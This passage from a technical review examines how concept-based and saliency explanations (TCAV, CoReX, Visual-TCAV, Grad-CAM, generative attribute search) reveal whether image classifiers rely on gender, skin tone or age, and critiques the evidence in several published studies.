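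| Photos | Prediction | V of 0.6 to 0.7 | V of 0.4 to 0.6 | V of 0.2 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Female | none | long; long hair; long black hair | long hair with a grey background |
| Original | Male | none | short; short hair; short black hair | neck; ear; hair with neck |
| Biased | Female | hair; black hair | long; long hair; long black hair | medium hair; shirt with hair |
| Biased | Male | neck | cheek; cheek with neck | jaw; face; nose |

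In the original version, "hair" by itself was not significantly associated with the prediction, but hair length was. Balayn and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on hair-length stereotypes and not on body shape. The reliance on hair length is plausible, and the decision tree also split on long hair first. It is harder to establish from a list of concepts that the network does not rely on body shape, because annotators name hair and ears more easily than body proportions.

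The ear and the neck may add little information beyond hair length. The researchers point out that long hair often covers them in the photos of women, so a visible ear could be another sign of short hair. Testing the ear only among people with short hair would help separate its effect from that of hair length. "Black" appears in the results for both genders, which the researchers attribute to the low diversity of photos taken in one city.

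In the biased version, the concepts describe the direction a person faces. A cheek, jaw or nose is visible from the front, while hair takes up much of the view from behind. Someone who didn't know how the photos had been chosen might conclude that the network treats cheeks as masculine. Combinations with NOT help prevent this misreading. "Hair and not nose" was more typical of the female class than "hair" alone, which fits a view from behind better than it fits any stereotype about women.

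The association rules, which the paper lists only for the biased version, are more puzzling. The strongest rules link long hair to "female", and short hair or hair with a neck to "male". No rule includes a cheek, jaw or nose. "Neck" alone has a lift of only 1.1 to 1.4, although its V is at least 0.6.

For two equally common classes, V = (lift − 1) × √(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of images with the concept. A lift of at most 1.4 and a V of at least 0.6 are compatible only if annotators marked a neck in at least 69% of all the images, including more than 40% of those showing women from behind. That seems unlikely because so many of the women have long hair. The rules and the published tree, which starts with "long" and leaves out "hair", look much more like the test results for the original photos. Perhaps both come from the original version and the table lists them in the wrong place.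 If so, all three methods identify hair length as the main cue in the original photos, and only the tests cover the biased version.

Balayn and colleagues report no intervention for either version. One could test the original by editing the length of people's hair, and the biased version by using unedited PA-100K images of women who face the camera. If the network labelled most of these women male, it would have learned the direction people face rather than their gender.

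### CoReX and the smiling mouth

Finzel and colleagues applied CoReX to Adience, a collection of face photos taken in everyday settings and labelled by gender. They expected the rules to describe where certain features are, such as the position of hair, which depends on its length. They fine-tuned only the last layers of a VGG16 network and learned rules from 200 photos of women and 200 of men.

The rules for "female" used hair, eyes and a smiling mouth, and a second rule learner, Popper, used similar concepts. The most representative group of images shared the relation "eyes above a smiling mouth". Eyes are above the mouth in any upright face, so the smile is presumably the informative part.

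Smiling would be a stereotyped cue for "female". In the test sample, the network labelled 36 of the 200 men female and 21 of the 200 women male. If smiling pushes the network towards "female", the 36 misclassified men should smile more often than the other 164. The published results don't include this comparison.

The network's F1 score dropped when the researchers switched off the filters in the rules for women, which shows that its accuracy depends on those filters. But they switched off all ten together, so the experiment can't show whether the hair, the eyes or the smile was responsible. A filter that people named "smiling mouth" might also respond to visible teeth or lipstick.

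Switching off the six filters in the rules for men made little difference, possibly because the network predicts "male" mainly when it detects no signs of "female". A rule for "male" would then describe what men's faces contain but not what the network uses to make its prediction. The intervention therefore gives some support to the rules for women and very little to those for men.

### Lipstick and beards in CelebA

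CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photos, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, including lipstick, moustache and necktie. These labels let researchers build concept vectors without collecting their own example pictures.

In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet50V2 network on CelebA to predict gender and tested the concepts "lipstick" and "beard". Ordinary TCAV uses only the signs of the directional derivatives, so it treats small and large effects the same. Visual-TCAV estimates the size of each concept's contribution in each image.

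The method first calculates a weight p_i for each filter i by subtracting the filter's average activation on images without the concept from its average on images with it, then averaging the difference over all positions. The weighted sum of the filters' activation maps, scaled to between 0 and 1, gives a map M of where the network recognises the concept.

The next step uses integrated gradients. This technique raises the activations gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up the gradients along the way, so that the contributions sum to the total change in the class score. If IG_i is the scaled contribution of filter i at a given position, the concept's attribution is

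a = Σ_positions M × Σ_i p_i IG_i,

with negative weights and contributions set to zero. Suppose M is 0.5 at one position, and two filters there have weights of 1 and 0.2 and contributions of 0.10 and 0.20. That position adds 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.04) = 0.07 to the attribution.

Both lipstick and beard contributed significantly to the gender predictions, and De Santis and colleagues warn that relying on lipstick could lead to biased predictions. When a concept appears in only some images of a class, they average over those images alone. This keeps a rare concept from looking unimportant, but the average then doesn't show how many predictions the concept affects.

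They also removed concepts from the network's activations. At each position, they subtracted the part of the activations that pointed along the concept vector, as far as it exceeded the average for images without the concept. They did this in ten steps and recorded the class score each time:

| Concept's rank by attribution | Average score during removal | Average gain from restoring the concept | Score after full removal |
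|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.87 | 2.23 | 3.64 |
| Second | 8.70 | −0.07 | 8.77 |

The last column follows from the other two. The concept ranked first clearly affected the score, while the second had almost no effect. The published averages don't show which concept ranked first, but it was probably lipstick for "female" and beard for "male". If the network has a single output, with positive scores for one gender and negative scores for the other, an average score of 3.64 would still leave a typical prediction unchanged.

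This is the strongest intervention among the gender classifiers, but it may not have removed lipstick alone. The positive examples were CelebA photos with lipstick, and the negative examples were photos without it. Presumably, nearly everyone in the first group is a woman and nearly all the men are in the second. The difference between the groups' average activations therefore also reflects hair, face shape and anything else that differs between the genders in these photos. Removing that direction could lower the score for "female" even if the network ignored lipstick.

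Using only women for both sets of examples would largely solve the problem for lipstick, and using only men would do the same for beards. Editing the lipstick out of the photos would be another check.

A gender classifier with two classes can also rely on a cue's absence. In a validation experiment, De Santis and colleagues trained a network on images of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a different letter added to each class. When every training image had a letter, the network did not use the zebras' letter and predicted "zebra" whenever the other two letters were missing. Similarly, a network could predict "female" because there is no beard, which an explanation limited to features of women would miss.

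### Neckties and blond hair

Aslam and colleagues tested the concepts of baldness, moustache, lipstick and necktie on CelebA gender classifiers. They wanted to find out whether TCAV gives similar scores at different layers, so they report the agreement between layers in the paper and put the scores in the supplementary materials. Scores can be wrong even when they match perfectly across layers, and the agreement figures don't show whether a necktie makes a prediction of "male" more likely.

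The necktie scores in the paper itself come from a different task, predicting whether a person has blond hair. About 99.35% of the blond people in CelebA wear no necktie, so a network might learn to treat a necktie as evidence against blond hair. That percentage means little without the figure for people without blond hair, since most people in face photos probably don't wear a visible necktie.

Aslam and colleagues tested the necktie concept at five layers in each of three networks. When the concept vector was based on average activations, the TCAV score for "not blond" was 1.000 in all 15 cases. When the vector came from a support vector machine, the scores ranged from 0.452 to 1.000, and three were not significant. The researchers take the high scores to confirm that the vectors represent neckties, because they had expected the network to learn this shortcut.

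The necktie vector has the same weakness as the lipstick vector. Its examples were CelebA photos with and without a necktie, and most people who wear neckties are men. The score could mean that the network uses neckties (a proxy for gender), that it uses some other sign of gender, or that it has learned to associate being male with not being blond (direct use of a sensitive attribute). Neither neckties nor gender is relevant to the task. Comparing men with and without neckties would help distinguish these explanations. The study includes no intervention on the photos or the activations.

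### Doctors and nurses

Tong and Kagal deliberately induced the second kind of reliance. They collected 800 photos of doctors and 800 of nurses, balanced by gender and skin colour, and fine-tuned five AlexNet networks on different mixtures of them. In the first mixture, all the doctors were men and all the nurses were women. The third was balanced, and the fifth was the reverse of the first.

The first network recognised 81.0% of male doctors but only 62.8% of female doctors, and 77.5% of female nurses but only 57.0% of male nurses. Averaged over the two jobs, its accuracy was 69.0% for men and 70.2% for women, so an audit that compared only overall error rates by gender would have found almost no difference. A test set with the same bias as the training photos would have been even more misleading, because the network scored 79.3% there, higher than the balanced network's 77.8%.

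Tong and Kagal then examined whether explanations reflected these differences. They used Grad-CAM, a saliency method that highlights the regions that contributed most to a class score, and checked by eye 50 maps for each combination of job and gender. They counted a map as a sign of gender bias if it focused on the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear. A hijab counted and a surgical cap did not, because both men and women wear surgical caps. They also calculated TCAV scores for the concepts "men" and "women", using 100 pictures of each:

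| Men among the training doctors | Accuracy gap, in points | Maps showing bias | Difference in TCAV scores, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 19% | 44.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 20% | 37.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 16% | 6.5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 18% | 32.5 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 19% | 34.5 |

The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women within each job, averaged over the two jobs. For the balanced network, the published accuracies give a gap of 4.0, not 2.0, but this does not change the pattern.

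The share of maps that showed bias barely changed, but how often the network was wrong when it focused on such features did change. Among people whose maps highlighted the face or hair, the network trained on male doctors and female nurses misclassified 7 of 8 female doctors and 8 of 11 male nurses, but only 1 of 9 female nurses. These counts are small, but the differences are as expected.

The TCAV difference separates the balanced network from the others, but it is almost as large when 75% of the doctors are male as when all of them are, although the accuracy gap is 3.7 rather than 19.4. Tong and Kagal conclude that explanations estimate the degree of bias poorly. That is right if "bias" means unequal accuracy. But a network may respond to gender in every photo and still make few extra mistakes, because clothing usually affects its prediction more. The experiment didn't separately measure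 how much each network used gender, so it can't show whether TCAV misestimated that use.

A more serious problem is that the scores don't reveal which job the network trained on male doctors and female nurses associates with men. The "men" concept scored 100% for "doctor", as expected, but also 98% for "nurse". The "women" concept scored 54% and 56%, respectively. Taken literally, the scores for "men" mean that making a person look more like a man raised both class scores in nearly every photo.

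These figures are also hard to reconcile with the method as described. Tong and Kagal say that they used each gender as the counterexample for the other. The two concept vectors should then point in nearly opposite directions, and their scores for a class should add up to about 100%, but the totals are between 149% and 174%. Either the set-up differed from the description or something else affected the calculation.

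None of the tests changed a person's apparent gender in a photo, but the changes to the training data provide a different kind of causal evidence. Accuracy on female doctors was 62.8% when all the doctors in the training data were men and 82.2% when half were women, so the first network had probably learned something related to gender. It could have relied on the face, a proxy such as hair, or a difference in posture or background that happened to distinguish the photos of men from those of women. Swapping only the faces would show whether the network relied on the face or on posture or background.

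When a classifier has two biases, the stronger one can hide the other. Tong and Kagal trained a network to separate basketball from volleyball players using photos in which the basketball players were more often men and more often wore red. Most Grad-CAM maps highlighted the jersey and shorts, and the researchers found it difficult to estimate the effect of gender.

### Age and skin tone

In these studies, skin tone appears mostly as an unwanted influence on other measurements. Tong and Kagal noticed that their pictures for the "men" and "women" concepts showed mostly white people. Both concepts scored higher for volleyball players than for basketball players, and they concluded that the vectors were measuring race and gender together. They add that such a skew is hard to detect without detailed labels. A concept set prepared by someone else may have the same problem unnoticed.

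Classifiers of medical images may also rely on sensitive attributes. Aslam and colleagues tested neural networks that classify melanoma for their use of eight concepts, such as irregular streaks and a typical pigment network. All eight describe the lesion, so the results can't show whether the classifiers also use the patient's skin tone or age. If most of the example images for "irregular streaks" came from patients with light skin, reliance on skin tone could even look like reliance on streaks.

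One could test whether a classifier relies on skin tone by changing the colour of the skin around the lesion and leaving the lesion untouched. Age is harder to test because it can be medically relevant, and because wrinkles, sun damage and hair may all change with it. One would first have to decide whether the diagnosis should depend on age at all.

The difference between unequal errors and reliance matters for these attributes too. As an example of bias, Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, mention a gender classifier whose predictions differ between women of different skin colours. Their formal definition is stricter. It compares two versions of the same image that differ only in the attribute s:

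P(prediction | image with s = s₁) = P(prediction | image with s = s₂).

If s is age, the two images show the same person when young and when old, and a fair gender classifier should give both the same result. Comparing two groups of women doesn't meet this standard, because the groups may also differ in lighting, clothing or pose.

### Searching for an attribute nobody has named

Auditors can only test attributes they think of. Gender and age are obvious candidates, but Li and Xu point out that people may overlook others that are correlated with gender, such as hair length or the presence of children. Their method searches for such attributes without a list of concepts or concept labels.

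It uses a generative model, which turns a list of numbers z into an image. Earlier research had found that a flat boundary in the space of these lists can separate the values of an attribute, such as young and old faces. Moving straight across the boundary, in a direction w, then changes the attribute gradually. Li and Xu start from a random z, take several steps along w, generate an image at each step and run the classifier on all of them. They look for the direction that minimises

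L = −log[ (1/(N − 1)) Σ_i |P_{i+1} − P_i| ],

where P_i is the classifier's probability for the i-th of N images. The loss is low when the probability changes a lot. If four images get probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the average change is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. If they get 0.50, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51, the average change is only 0.023 and the loss is 3.76, so the search prefers the first direction.

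Without another condition, the search would find the attribute that the classifier is supposed to predict. For a gender classifier, it would find gender, because the output changes when a face turns from male to female. Li and Xu therefore add a penalty that pushes w towards a right angle with the direction of the target attribute and with the directions of any biases the user already knows about. A person then looks at the generated images and names the attribute that changes, such as age if the faces get older from left to right.

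Li and Xu tested the method on two datasets designed for separating the factors that make up an image, on attribute classifiers for two face datasets, and on object and scene classifiers trained on ImageNet and Places. The baselines were methods that split images into independent factors without labels, such as β-VAE and Hessian Penalty. Li and Xu report that their method can correctly discover the biased attribute in the first two experiments. For the object and scene classifiers, they relied on example images and a user study.

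The search has an advantage over tests, rules and trees because it intervenes on images and observes how the classifier responds. But as with other generated edits, correlated features may change together. If the generator adds glasses as it ages a face, a person could name the attribute "age" even though the classifier responds only to the glasses. Adding glasses to young faces would be a simple check.

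The penalty may also make proxies harder to find. Long hair and gender are correlated, so their directions in the generator may overlap. For a gender classifier, forcing w to be orthogonal to the gender direction removes the shared part. The search can still find variation in hair length unrelated to gender, but it may underestimate how much the classifier relies on hair in ordinary photos.

SAIA (2025) uses a self-reflective agent to search for attributes a classifier may rely on. The agent is an AI system that proposes attributes, tests them and revises its proposals based on the results. It can state an attribute in words, so a person doesn't have to guess what a series of generated faces has in common.

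Any search of this kind selects the attribute with the largest effect it can find, so measuring that effect on the images used for the search will tend to overestimate it. With Li and Xu's method, one can generate faces from new random lists and again measure the change in the classifier's output along the same direction. Measuring the change along a few hundred random directions as well would show how much the output varies when a face changes arbitrarily.
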